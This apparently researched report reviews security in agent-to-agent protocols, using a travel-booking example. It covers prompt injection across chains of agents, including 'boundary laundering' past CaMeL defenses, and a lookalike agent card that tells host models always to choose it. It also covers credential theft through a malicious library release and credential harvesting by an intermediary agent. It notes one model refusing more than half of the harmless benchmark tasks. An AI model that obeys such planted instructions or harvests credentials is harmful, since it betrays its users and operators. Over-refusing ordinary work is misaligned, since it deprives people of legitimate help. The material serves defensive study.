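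In the cloaking test, the hostile agent had instructions to label its output as fabricated, and the attack counted as successful if the system did not detect the agent. A system with no component for comparing results with cards will always fail that test, however good its model is.

The samples are also only meant to show developers how the A2A protocol works, and a company running a public booking service would probably add rate limits and a login. Li and colleagues didn't test any company's live service, so we can't tell from their results how many deployed systems are vulnerable, though the results still matter to developers who start from the samples.

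The models date from 2025. A newer model might refuse to fetch an internal address, but it can do little about flooding, because it should still pause a task to ask for missing dates.

### Limits on paused tasks

A2A sets no timeout for paused tasks, so each server's developers have to guard against flooding. Lotfi and colleagues note that an agent and its client may also keep exchanging questions and answers without limit.

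Suppose the booking company's server has 100 task slots, and a paused task keeps its slot. An attacker repeatedly asks for hotels without giving dates and ignores every question the server sends back. With no limits, the attacker eventually holds all 100 slots, leaving none for other customers.

The developers now allow each client five paused tasks and cancel any task that has waited ten minutes. At a steady rate of requests, the number of slots the attacker can hold is the smallest of three quantities:

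slots held = min(100, 5 × accounts, 10 × requests per minute)

The last quantity comes from the timeout. If one new paused task arrives each minute and each lasts ten minutes, ten are waiting at any moment.

| Limits in force | Attacker | Slots held | Slots left for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 account | 100 | 0 |
| Timeout only | 1 account, 2 requests a minute | 20 | 80 |
| Timeout only | 1 account, 10 requests a minute | 100 | 0 |
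| Limit per client only | 1 account | 5 | 95 |
| Both | 8 accounts, 10 requests a minute | 40 | 60 |
| Both | 20 accounts, 10 requests a minute | 100 | 0 |

A timeout alone barely slows the attacker, since any program can send ten requests a minute, but it does let the server recover within ten minutes of the attack's end. The limit per client is much more effective if accounts are hard to get, but it helps very little if anyone can register 20 of them in an afternoon.

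Both limits also affect honest customers. A traveller who spends 15 minutes looking for a passport loses the booking. All of the travel company's travellers count as one client, so with a limit of five, the sixth who forgets to mention a departure city has to wait until one of the other five answers. If the developers raise the travel company's limit to 50, one malicious traveller can use up all 50 through the travel agent, unless the travel company limits its own users.

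The developers could instead save each paused task to disk and free its slot. The attacker would then use up storage, which is cheaper but still limited. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a researcher asked live agents she didn't own to remember every conversation, and they kept a growing file for her. She then sent emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, and after ten of them the mail server stopped working. The agent never told its owner about the storage it was using. Each email was acceptable by itself, so only a limit on the total would have helped.

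### Limits on loops and spending

Loops need a different limit. In the hotel and flight example, the host agent can count the rounds and return its best answer after, say, three. It can also track which tasks wait for which others and refuse any new dependency that would create a loop. Both methods work while one host coordinates everything. Agents at different companies would need a shared delegation record, which A2A lacks.

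*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) limits spending instead of rounds, measured in tokens, the units of text that models process and providers charge for. The limit is meant to guard against an attacker who plants oversized or misleading content in tool results, or returns errors that make an agent retry endlessly. Because the agent may still finish its task, the attack can go unnoticed until the bill arrives. An earlier study that the paper cites found increases of up to 658 times in the cost of a single query.

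In this design, a gateway handles every model call. Before each call, it calculates the maximum cost from the length of the input and the maximum permitted output. If the remaining budget is too small, the gateway blocks the call. Each part of a task receives its budget only once, so an agent that retries or changes its plan gets nothing extra. A part that runs out may draw on a small shared recovery fund, which is never refilled.

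In experiments, this kept total consumption within bounds and preserved performance on normal tasks. It requires the operator to map out the steps of each supported task beforehand and to control every model and tool call. The travel company could cap its own agent's consumption this way, but not what the booking company's agent consumes on its behalf.

### A test with 2026 models

*Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent models, GPT-5.6 Terra, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax-M3, over A2A, ANP and the Bot Coordination Service (BCS), a centrally managed system for connecting agents. The attacker is an ordinary participant with valid credentials. The study excluded attacks that rely on volume, so it adds no evidence about flooding.

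It does address the weakness in A2ASecBench's definition of success, by measuring how often an attack took effect at its point of entry and then how often those successes changed the outcome of the task. Each of the 975 scenarios it uses has a harmless version and a hostile one, which differ in one thing the attacker controls. In one scenario, a misleading service description leads a coordinator to ask the wrong service whether a payment has approval. That counts as a success at the point of entry, but the attack causes no harm if the payment operator then checks the real records and holds the payment.

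On A2A, between 97.6% and 99.9% of attacks took effect at the point of entry, depending on the model, and 83% to 86% of those changed the outcome. Newer models were hardly better than older ones at keeping hostile content out, but they stopped roughly one attack in six later. Some agents asked for more evidence, and some wrote their own scripts to check a suspicious claim.

The gap was sometimes much wider. On ANP, attacks that tried to give returned text more authority than it should have took effect in 89% to 97% of cases, but only 7% to 19% of those changed the outcome. A benchmark that counts only delivery can therefore overstate the harm by anywhere from very little to many times over.

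Liu and colleagues express the limit of format checks as a short rule:

authorized = valid and allowed

A message is valid if it meets the protocol's requirements for identity and format, which schema validation and signatures help check. It is allowed to influence an action only if the task gives its sender that authority. Checking this requires information about the task and who may decide what.

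The researchers built a guardrail that has this information. It applies fixed rules when an agent selects a peer, routes a message, reads a result or reuses an old one, and uses a language model only for unclear cases. It can also let an agent use a result as information without letting that result authorize a tool call. They tested it on the finance scenarios with MiniMax-M3.

| Measure, A2A finance scenarios | No guardrail | With guardrail |
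|---|---|---|
| Attacks that took effect at the point of entry | 90.9% | 48.2% |
| Share of those that changed the outcome | 72.2% | 20.1% |
| Scenario pairs that ran to completion | 99.4% | 96.4% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives a rough estimate of the share of attacks that did harm, which fell from about 66% to about 10%. The estimate is rough because both rows are averages over several types of attack. The guardrail was less effective on ANP, and for one type of attack on BCS it reduced completion to 76.7%. The language model that ran the agents also judged the less clear-cut outcomes, so the judge may have shared some of the agents' blind spots. The payments and records were simulated.

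### Keeping a peer's text away from tool choice

All the checks described so far are meant to detect hostile messages. Another approach is to accept that some will get through and to prevent the model that reads them from choosing tools.

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, the best-known design of this kind, in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), an extension, explains how its parts fit together. Suppose the traveller asks for a flight under $600 and wants the itinerary sent to a sister, whose address is in the request.

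1. A planning model reads the traveller's request and the descriptions of the tools, but nothing from outside. It writes a short program that gets an offer from the booking agent, reads the price, books if the price is below $600, and emails the sister.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a value from the booking agent's reply, a second model extracts it. This model has no tools.
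4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks those labels against the operator's security rules.

Text from outside can influence which planned steps run and what data they use, but it can't create new steps. If the booking agent's reply contains an instruction to send the traveller's calendar, the second model may well be misled, but the program has no step that sends a calendar. The model could still return a false price and so cause a booking the traveller didn't want.

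*From Models to Services* (2026) points out that this design can't express a task whose steps have to depend on untrusted content. That is a serious restriction for A2A, where a remote agent may pause at any time to ask for something. If the booking agent asks which of two airports the traveller prefers, the program can answer only if the planning model planned for that question. CaMeL would have stopped the financial assistant's unwanted share purchase, but it would also stop some ordinary clarifications. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than simpler filters because the programs it writes are long.

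### How the protection fails between agents

Giving every agent its own copy of CaMeL doesn't protect the group. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, using three CaMeL agents running on GPT-5.2. The user asked the agents to summarize job applicants' details and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. A coordinating agent got the details from a database agent and passed the summary to a notification agent. The database contained an injected instruction to email the details to an outsider.

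The first two agents followed their programs. But the coordinating agent put the summary inside its request to the notification agent, whose planning model treats the whole request as coming from its user. The model read the injected instruction in the summary and wrote a program that also sent the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", because text that one agent correctly treats as untrusted becomes trusted when it reaches the next.

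Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into instructions, which the receiving planner reads, and data, which it never sees. The sender's interpreter keeps anything derived from a tool's output out of the instructions. In the example, the notification agent would receive an instruction to send the attached text to the colleague, with the summary attached as data.

The researchers tested this on a version of AgentDojo, a standard set of office, banking, Slack and travel tasks with injected instructions. They divided the tasks among several agents and ran 949 attacks against each model in each configuration.

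| Model | Attacks succeeding, no CaMeL | Attacks succeeding, multi-CaMeL | Harmless tasks completed, no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

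On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate copy of CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that succeeded against the separate copies used boundary laundering. Fable 5's completion figures are low because it refused more than half of the harmless tasks, possibly having associated the benchmark with attacks. On the tasks it accepted, its completion rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

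The older models that most needed protection lost most of their usefulness when it was added. GPT-4.1 went from completing more than three-quarters of its tasks to completing about a quarter. GPT-5.5's completion rate fell by about 21 percentage points with no measurable gain in security, because none of the attacks had worked on it without the protection. GPT-5.5 could still be vulnerable to other attacks, since the benchmark uses only fixed ones. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which people who could adapt their attacks succeeded against every leading model tested. An operator therefore has to weigh a known loss of usefulness against an attack rate that nobody can measure well.

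Multi-CaMeL also assumes a hierarchy in which each agent has one parent and trusts it as its user. That suits a single company's system, but the travel company can't make the booking company run the special interpreter, and the booking agent gets no protection if the travel agent is hostile. The researchers leave networks of peers to future work. They also acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter can miss some indirect ways untrusted data affects a value, and that their version has the same flaw.

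### Cheaper versions of the same idea

CaMeL depends on a model that can write a working program. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL with 15 models that anyone can download, most of them small enough to run on a company's own machines. It compared CaMeL with three other designs in which the agent's model writes its own restrictions. In Progent these are a list of permissions, in IPIGuard a map of planned tool calls, and in DRIFT an expected sequence of calls with conditions on their contents.

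| Defense | Attacks succeeding | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.66% | 50.2% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 4.85% | 40.6% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 3.12% | 35.7% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 1.54% | 34.9% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 0.14% | 27.2% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0.00% | 29.0% | 17,100 |

Attacks got through when a small model wrote a bad permission list, but when it wrote a bad program for CaMeL, the program usually didn't run, so the task failed safely. With one model, this happened in 68% of cases.

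In CapLite, the researchers' own design, the model commits to every action that changes something before it reads any outside text. Ordinary code, rather than restrictions written by the model, then checks that each recipient, amount and destination appears in the user's request. If a traveller's request names neither the flight nor the price, CapLite has to ask for confirmation, which counted as a failure in the experiment.

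CapLite doesn't control what an agent writes in its messages. If the traveller has approved a message to the booking agent, an injected instruction might still influence its contents, including private details the agent has read. The first session smuggling demonstration involved this kind of leak.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) deals with leaks by restricting combinations of actions. Code outside the model tracks what an agent has done in a session and blocks any action that would complete a forbidden combination, such as reading private data and then sending something to an outsider. No attempt to steal data succeeded on AgentDojo or on the 544 data-theft cases of another benchmark, InjecAgent, but usefulness fell by 8.6 percentage points. *SafeFlow* (2026) extends this kind of tracking to several agents. It follows untrusted content from one agent to the next and holds back irreversible actions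 until it has checked the whole path.

Such rules are hard to apply to a travel agent, which has to read the traveller's calendar and then write to another company. The operator would need an exception that covers the travel dates but not the rest of the calendar.

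## Whether an agent can rely on a peer built by another developer

The travel company would need fewer of these defenses if its agent dealt only with honest, competent booking agents, but an unfamiliar agent's card does little to help it find them. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, a card must list the agent's skills but can omit signatures and the name of the company behind the agent.

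### How a client chooses among strangers

A2A lets clients find agent cards through a registry but has no standard one, and the Agentic AI Foundation warns that companies with many agents will have to build or buy their own index. A2A also doesn't define what any skill means, so two companies might both tag a skill "flights" when one sells tickets and the other only tracks delays.

A client can match a task to an agent in two ways. Its developer can write a routing table that assigns each kind of task to a named agent, or its language model can read the agents' cards and choose one. Someone has to update the routing table to add each new agent. A model can use new agents immediately, but its choice depends on the agents' descriptions of themselves.

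A criminal can exploit this by copying the booking company's card, changing the network address and publishing the copy under a similar domain name. The connection to that domain is encrypted and has a valid certificate, because this kind of certificate proves only that the server controls the domain. In the A2ASecBench tests described earlier, models chose a fake card about 82% of the time.

Ordinary code can do some of this checking. Docs.rs' *zeph-a2a 0.22.1* documents a client library that can compare the address where it found a card with the address on the card. This catches a card that sends traffic to an unrelated host, but not a criminal who uses a lookalike domain for both addresses, so somebody still has to confirm the real company's domain.

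An agent can also attract tasks if its card exaggerates its abilities. LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle* describes a demonstration in which a consultant in SpiderLabs, the company's security research team, connected a host agent to four dummy agents. One repeated text, one reported the weather, one converted currencies, and one belonged to the attacker. In the last agent's card, the attacker claimed the agent was good at everything and told the reader always to choose it.

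The consultant then asked for the value of one British pound in US dollars. In its written reasoning, the host's model identified the currency converter as the most appropriate agent, but it chose the attacker's agent, citing that agent's versatility and priority.

In the demonstration's scenario, the attacker has already broken into one agent on a company's approved list, perhaps through a flaw in its operating system. That agent normally receives only one kind of task. By rewriting its card, the attacker can attract all the other kinds too, read the data that users send with them, and return answers with small errors, such as a slightly wrong exchange rate.

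LevelBlue reports testing only one question on one unnamed model. The agent card also combined a boast with an instruction, so we can't tell whether the boast alone would have been enough. The model is probably old, because the dummy agents published their cards at a path that A2A replaced in July 2025. A routing table that sends currency questions to the currency converter would defeat the attack whatever model the client uses.

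The hardest case is an agent whose card is accurate but incomplete. A booking agent might sell real tickets and also keep a copy of every passport number. The travel agent using it can't see the copying because execution is opaque. The travel agent may be able to catch bad work, for example by asking the airline whether a ticket number exists, but copying data leaves no trace in the result.

### How card signing works

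Signing lets a client detect a forged or altered card. Suppose the booking company signs its card and the travel company checks it:

1. The booking company's software puts the card, without its signature field, into a canonical form, which is one agreed way of writing the same data.
2. It writes a short header that names the signing algorithm and gives an identifier for the key. The header may also include a web address where readers can fetch the public key.
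3. It signs the header and the card with the company's private key and attaches the signature to the card.
4. The travel company's software uses the identifier to find the matching public key.
5. It confirms that the algorithm is on its own list of accepted algorithms.
6. It puts the card it received into the canonical form and checks the signature. If anyone has changed the card's contents since the booking company signed it, the check fails.

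The canonical form is necessary because a signature covers an exact sequence of bytes. Cards use JSON, a text format in which the order of the fields doesn't matter, and different programs write them in different orders. Docs.rs' *car-a2a 0.6.0* gives the example of standard Rust and Python libraries, which could turn the same card into different bytes. Without the canonical form, an unaltered card might fail the signature check.

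The list of accepted algorithms stops an attacker from choosing how the client checks the signature. AG2's *card signing*, part of the agent framework's documentation, tells developers to list only the algorithms they issue and never to accept an algorithm just because a card names it.

### What a signature proves

Most of a signature's value depends on the fourth step, finding the key. A criminal can create a pair of keys, sign a false card with the private key, and put the address of the public key in the header. If the client fetches the key from that address, the false card will pass the signature check.

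| Where the client gets the public key | What a valid signature shows |
|---|---|
| An address on the card | Someone signed this card, and nobody has changed it since |
| The publisher's website | Someone who could publish on that website signed the card |
| A list the client's operator compiled after contacting the publisher | Someone with that company's private key signed the card |

Fetching a key from an address on the card also makes server-side request forgery possible. The zeph-a2a library avoids both problems by using only keys the operator stored beforehand.

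Many clients won't check the signatures on agent cards. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a vendor's guide, says the specification recommends, but doesn't require, that clients verify any signatures they find. The zeph-a2a library ignores signatures by default, though it can require them. A criminal can avoid verification by publishing an unsigned copy of a partner's card, which looks like any other unsigned card. The travel company therefore has to know which of its partners sign their cards, and reject unsigned cards that use those partners' names.

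Some evidence from another protocol suggests that optional signatures cause problems. In *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2025) found serious integrity and confidentiality flaws in the Agent Communication Protocol, now part of A2A. They traced these flaws mainly to the protocol's flexibility, especially its optional enforcement of signatures.

Publishers can also undermine their own signatures by signing cards with known test keys. Standards documents print these keys as examples, including the private half, so anyone can sign with them. Lumar's *A2A agent card*, a list of automated checks, includes a check for cards signed this way. The vendor's guide notes that A2A leaves the client's operator to work out how to learn of stolen private keys and stop accepting them.

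Even a correctly verified signature doesn't show whether the agent can do what its card describes, as Lotfi and colleagues point out in their finding on unattested skills.

### Attestation and curated registries

Lotfi and colleagues propose that a third party, the attester, vouch for an agent's skills. The attester would sign a statement linking a skill, the agent's identity, the agent's signing key and a validity period. The client's operator would choose which attesters to trust and store their keys in advance. The client would check for a valid statement before delegating a sensitive task. A2A could introduce this through its existing extension system.

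The proposal doesn't settle who would do the testing or pay for it. To attest that an agent can book flights, an attester would need to define that ability, build tests for it, and repeat them as agents change. An agent's operator can replace its language model or rewrite its instructions without changing the card or the key. If an attestation lasts 90 days and the operator updates the agent every 30 days, clients will be using the tested version for only the first 30 days. A shorter attestation period would reduce the problem but require more tests.

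An agent might also behave well during a test and badly afterwards. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that attestation doesn't cover what an agent does at run time. Attestation may be most useful for facts that don't depend on the model's behavior, such as whether the booking company is a registered business with a license to sell tickets. Verifying these facts won't stop the booking company from copying passport numbers, but it gives the travel company someone to hold responsible.

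The operator of a curated registry reviews agents before listing them and can remove a bad one for every client at once. Many small companies could share the cost of one careful review. But new developers have to wait for approval, and every client depends on the registry. An attacker who takes control of the registry, or of the connection to it, could change the entries for hundreds of honest agents.

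### Three commerce platforms

A study from Ariel University in Israel examined what happens when agents trust such sources too readily. In July 2026, Louck (2026), in *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, reported 33 vulnerabilities in three systems that let agents find services and pay for them:

- CoralOS, a server that coordinates agents and handles payments in cryptocurrency, had 11. One of these is a combination of three others.
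- uAgents, a Python framework from the company Fetch.ai, had eight.
- AP2, Google's Agent Payments Protocol, had 14. Louck tested version 0.2.0 and mainly examined its sample code in Python.

Agents built with uAgents find each other through a central directory called the Almanac. Louck pointed the real uAgents library at a false directory, which returned the attacker's address in place of another agent's. The library didn't check for a signature or confirm that the address belonged to the agent it had asked for. It then sent the attacker a message containing a dummy payment credential.

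CoralOS accepted agent descriptions from its marketplace in the same way. When it hired an agent through another server, it also used whatever wallet address that server supplied for the payment. A malicious server could therefore supply an attacker's address. Louck confirmed that CoralOS accepted the false address, but didn't complete a transfer on the blockchain.

A third flaw in CoralOS exposed credentials. The server put each agent's secret in the web address the agent connected to, and it logged those addresses by default. Anyone who could read the log could take over the agent's session. Louck combined the three flaws in a single run, using a poisoned marketplace entry to influence the agent, the log to take over its session, and a false wallet address to redirect the payment.

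The 14 findings in AP2 help to separate faults in code from faults in a protocol. Three exist only in the Python sample, and the equivalent Go code handles the same cases correctly. Eight are in both versions or in code they share. The other three come from the AP2 specification, which omits some checks, including one on who may receive a payment.

Louck calls most of these flaws "structural", meaning that an attack works whichever language model the agent uses, and reports a 100% success rate wherever the study measured one on a running system. That rate applies once the attacker has the necessary position, such as control of the directory or access to the logs, and doesn't measure how hard that position is to reach. Louck established all but one of the AP2 findings by analyzing code. One of the uAgents findings is a bug that saves the wrong wallet key and can lock users out of their money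 without any attacker being involved.

Race conditions are another exception. Two requests can arrive so close together that a server approves both before it records either, which lets a customer spend the same money twice. In one test with two server processes, this happened in 30% to 57% of trials with ordinary timing and in every trial when Louck synchronized the requests. It never happened with a single process.

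The study also tested whether a model would follow a false compliance note in a payment agent's description and send money to the attacker's wallet. It ran 180 trials on each of eight models. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the attacker's wallet every time, Mistral Large 99% of the time, GPT-4o 68% and Llama 3.3 70B 10%. Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. Claude 3 Haiku is a small, cheap model, so Louck attributes the difference to safety training rather than size. A model with no failures in 180 trials could still have a true failure rate of up to 2%, which is too high for a service that handles thousands of payments.

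Louck proposes PCAT, a defensive program placed between agents and the services they use. It blocks unsigned registry responses, ties payment addresses to verified identities, and handles competing payment requests one at a time. In tests, it stopped attacks from four of the five groups of structural flaws without blocking any of 10,000 harmless requests. It could only warn about credentials in web addresses.

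PCAT works without changes to the three platforms' code, but it can't check a registry's signature until the registry starts signing. It would also accept a false entry signed with a stolen registry key. Louck suggests that both the agent's publisher and the registry could sign each entry, or that the registry could record its entries in a public log where outsiders would notice a secret change. Fourteen of the vulnerabilities are in parts of the platforms that PCAT doesn't cover.

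When Louck published the study, CoralOS and Fetch.ai had not responded to the reports, and Google's reward program for open-source flaws had declined the ones about AP2. CoralOS had fixed one of its 11 problems in a newer version.

### The same message in two versions of A2A

Agents from two honest companies can also fail to work together because they follow different versions of a protocol. Version 1.0 of A2A, for example, changed the format of messages. The state of a task in progress was `working` in version 0.3 and is `TASK_STATE_WORKING` in version 1.0. Version 1.0 also removed the `kind` label that identified the type of many objects, so the receiving program now has to work out the type from which fields are present.

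| Message about a task in progress | Program that reads it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | Reads it correctly |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | Reads it correctly |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | Looks for a missing label and doesn't recognize the state |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | Doesn't recognize the state, unless it has a compatibility mode |

The result depends on how the developer's code handles an unknown value. If it stops with an error, the booking fails, but someone will notice. If it treats every unknown state as "still working", the travel agent might wait for a ticket that the booking agent has already issued, give up, and buy another. An older client may also have no standard way to check a signed card.

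The official SDKs for version 1.0 include a compatibility mode that can read the older format. This allows gradual upgrades, but it also keeps a second set of message-handling code in use, which an attacker can reach by sending older messages. Both versions are likely to remain in use for some time. The JavaScript SDK's stable release for version 1.0 came out on July 22, 2026, four months after the specification was finalized. The Agentic AI Foundation recommends running the SDK samples, which test a new server against clients of both versions.

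### Optional rules in MCP

Software can also differ when everyone uses the same version, because developers choose which optional rules to implement. In *Compatibility at a Cost*, Yang, Bai and Lu (2026) counted 275 rules in the June 2025 version of MCP. Only 59 (21.5%) were obligations for everyone, while 78 were obligations only in certain situations and 138 were recommendations or options.

The researchers then examined the ten official MCP SDKs. Their tool mapped each SDK's functions and the conditions under which the code calls them. For each rule, it used conventional analysis to find the relevant part of the map and a language model to judge whether the code there carried out the rule. The tool reported 1,270 omissions, which is about 46% of the possible combinations if it checked all 275 rules in all ten SDKs. Around 14% of the reported omissions, or perhaps 180, were false alarms.

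Yang and colleagues classed 1,265 of the 1,270 omissions as potentially exploitable, meaning that they could give an attacker control over the content or timing of a message. Because almost every omission met this test, the result doesn't help developers decide what to fix and mostly measures how incomplete the SDKs were. The maintainers' response is better evidence that some of the problems matter. They acknowledged 20 of the researchers' 26 reports, gave five high priority, and invited the researchers to contribute their tool to MCP's conformance tests.

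The paper's main example concerns changes to tools. MCP recommends that a server notify its clients when its list of tools changes, if the server has declared that it supports this. The TypeScript SDK sent the notification, but the Python SDK didn't. Yang and colleagues argue that a malicious server could therefore inject an instruction into a tool's description without alerting the client.

The example is weaker than it looks, because the attacker operates the server and could leave out the notification with any SDK. Adding the missing code would mainly help clients of honest servers. To protect against a hostile server, the client has to save the descriptions its operator approved, compare them with the current ones before each use, and ask for a new review if they differ.

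### A malicious release of Microsoft's agent library

Agents built on the same library all depend on whoever can publish a new version of it. On November 17, 2026, someone published two malicious versions of `agent-framework`, the main Python package for Microsoft Agent Framework, on the Python Package Index (PyPI), where most Python developers get their libraries. PyPI (2026) lists the package as containing all the framework's core and optional packages. The release notes in *github microsoft/agent-framework python-1.0.0* list one for A2A among the framework's packages.

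*Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), an analysis published by the security company Wiz, reports that version 1.26.1 appeared at 20:35 UTC and version 1.26.2 at 21:08, and that both were gone by about 21:30. Endor Labs' *agent-framework compromised* adds that the company's scanners detected each version within three minutes. By 21:13, PyPI no longer offered 1.26.1, but 1.26.2 had replaced it as the latest version.

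Both versions contained a program that stole credentials. It ran whenever Python started in an environment where the package was installed, even if no agent was running. It collected:

- passwords, tokens and keys from the environment's settings and from other running programs
- saved logins for Microsoft's Azure cloud, code repositories and package registries
- temporary Azure tokens, including some for databases of secrets and for stored files

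Version 1.26.2 could also request tokens from GitHub's automated build system. In some configurations, these tokens give access to a company's Azure account. The program used names that made it look like routine diagnostics.

The package has about 41,000 downloads a week, or roughly 220 in an average 55-minute period. The number of victims was probably smaller. The program sent everything to a free public service that stores a limited number of requests, and Read confirmed that the service captured at most 50. Each captured request could contain working credentials for an entire company.

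In *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update*, Taylor (2026) reported Microsoft's account on November 25 that the uploads were unauthorized and that the malicious code was in the published packages but not in the project's repository. According to that account, versions 1.26.0 and earlier were safe, as were the framework's other Python packages and its .NET version. Microsoft closed the repository as a precaution, and Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) reported on December 1 that there was still no date for reopening it.

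Microsoft hasn't said how the attacker was able to publish the packages. Read notes that someone used a stolen PyPI token earlier in the year to compromise another Microsoft package, durabletask, but found no link between the two incidents.

Taylor advises anyone who installed either version to treat the machine as compromised, replace every credential it could reach, and rebuild it from a clean copy. Going back to version 1.26.0 on the same machine isn't enough. PyPI removed the packages, but copies remained in companies' own caches and mirrors, where later builds could install them.

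### What pinning and provenance checks would have caught

Pinning means telling the installer to use one exact version of a library. A provenance check looks for evidence that a release came from the project's normal process. Version 1.26.1 would have failed this check because the public repository had no matching release. The version also lacked the source archive that normally accompanies each one.

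| Precaution | Would it have kept the malicious code out? | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning to exactly 1.26.0 | Yes, unless someone accepted an automatic update that evening | Security fixes don't arrive until someone changes the pin |
| Allowing any version from 1.26.0 up to 2.0 | No | |
| Waiting several days before installing a new release | Yes | Delays urgent fixes and relies on others to find the problem |
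| Requiring a matching release in the repository | Yes, for 1.26.1 | Doesn't catch malicious code added to the repository itself |

Pinning conflicts with updating, which is the only way users can fix most of the ordinary software flaws described earlier. A reasonable compromise is to pin every library, wait a few days before accepting routine releases, and install security fixes sooner, after checking where they came from. This is harder when a project doesn't label its security fixes, as happened with the x402 payment SDKs.

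The theft also shows how a library can defeat card signing. If the booking company had kept its signing key in the agent's settings, the malicious program would probably have taken it, and the thief could have signed false cards in the company's name. AG2 recommends keeping the key outside the program that serves the agent, for example in a separate service that signs on request. A thief with stolen cloud tokens might still be able to request signatures, but only until the company revoked the tokens.

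### Checks before connecting to an outside agent

An operator can check for most of these failures before its agent sends real data. The operator needs to repeat some checks because a partner's card, tools or model can change after the first review.

| Check | Failure it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the company's domain with the company itself and compare it with the card | Lookalike card | Someone breaks into the real website |
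| Get the signing key separately from the card, and reject unsigned cards from partners that sign | Forged or altered card | Someone steals the key |
| Use a routing table, or show the model only the agents approved for that kind of task | Exaggerated card that wins every task | An approved agent does its own job dishonestly |
| Send trial tasks with invented data and known answers | False claims about skills | The agent behaves differently in real use |
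| Require an attestation or a contract for sensitive tasks, and send only the data the task needs | Hidden behavior | The agent misuses the data it does receive |
| Approve payment addresses in advance | False wallet address from a registry or server | The approved payee is dishonest |
| Agree on a protocol version, and make unknown states cause an error | Mixed versions of A2A | The two companies read an optional rule differently |
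| Save approved tool descriptions and review any change | Silent changes by an MCP server | The tool's behavior changes but its description doesn't |
| Pin libraries and check where new releases came from | Malicious release | An attacker gets code into the official repository |

The travel company can pin its own libraries but can't see what the booking company has installed. If the booking company had installed version 1.26.1, its agent would have kept its usual domain, card and signature while a thief held its credentials. So the two companies also need to agree on how quickly each will report a theft to the other. The travel company also needs a way to stop sending tasks to the booking agent and cancel its access as soon as a report arrives.

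## Whether authentication can carry a user's authority through several agents

The payment agent in the travel example can confirm that the booking agent asked for a $600 charge, but not that a traveller agreed to it. Common authentication methods differ in how much they could help it confirm the traveller's agreement.

### What each method proves

An API key is a secret string that a service gives a customer, who then sends it with every request. It shows only that the sender knows the secret. A key usually belongs to an account rather than a person, and it works until someone revokes it.

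An OAuth bearer token can carry more information. The authorization server, which asks the user for consent and issues the token, can include the user's identity, a list of permissions called scopes, an expiry time, and an audience, meaning the service the token is for. But a bearer token doesn't show that the sender is the program it was issued to, and it may not involve a user. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) distinguishes clients that act for a user from clients that act on their own behalf, and the booking agent would probably call the payment agent on its own behalf.

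Mutual TLS shows that the client holds the private key for its certificate. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, 2026) recommends it for agents because the receiving agent can check the sender before processing any of the message.

| Method | What the receiving agent learns | Information about the user | What a thief needs |
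|---|---|---|---|
| API key | The sender knows an account's secret | Usually none | A copy of the key |
| Bearer token | An authorization server granted certain permissions | The user's identity, if the server included it | A copy of the token before it expires |
| Mutual TLS | The sender holds a particular private key | None | The private key |

Suppose the traveller logs in to the travel company, the travel agent sends the booking agent a bearer token in the travel company's name, and the booking agent connects to the payment agent with mutual TLS. All three checks succeed. The payment agent would receive the same request if the traveller had agreed to $450, had cancelled the trip, or didn't exist.

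The booking agent could add the traveller's name to its message, but it could just as easily add any other name. The payment agent needs a statement about the traveller that comes from a party it trusts and that the booking agent can't alter.

### How an intermediary can collect credentials

Lotfi and colleagues call this problem multi-hop identity loss. They trace it to A2A's rule that agents establish identity through the connection, not in the messages.

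The consequences are worse when an agent needs a credential from the user. In this version of their attack, the booking agent is dishonest:

1. The traveller logs in to the travel agent and asks for a flight.
2. The travel agent delegates the booking with its own credentials, so the traveller's identity goes no further.
3. The booking agent delegates the charge. The payment agent needs access to the traveller's bank account, so it pauses its task and reports that authorization is missing.
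4. The report passes back up the chain. A2A doesn't require it to identify the agent that needs the credential, the user it concerns, or the agents in between.
5. The travel agent shows the request to the traveller, who has no way to tell that it came from anyone else.
6. The traveller obtains a credential from the bank. The protocol doesn't tell the bank which agents are involved either.
7. The credential passes down the chain, and the booking agent keeps a copy.

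The payment goes through and the traveller gets a ticket, so nobody has a reason to investigate. The booking agent can reuse the credential later and collect credentials from other travellers.

A2A recommends sending a credential directly to the agent that needs it, or encrypting it for that agent. Lotfi and colleagues argue that agents in a longer chain can't apply this advice reliably, because the protocol never identifies the agent that made the request. A dishonest booking agent could present its own encryption key as the payment agent's, and the travel agent would then encrypt the credential in a form the booking agent could read.

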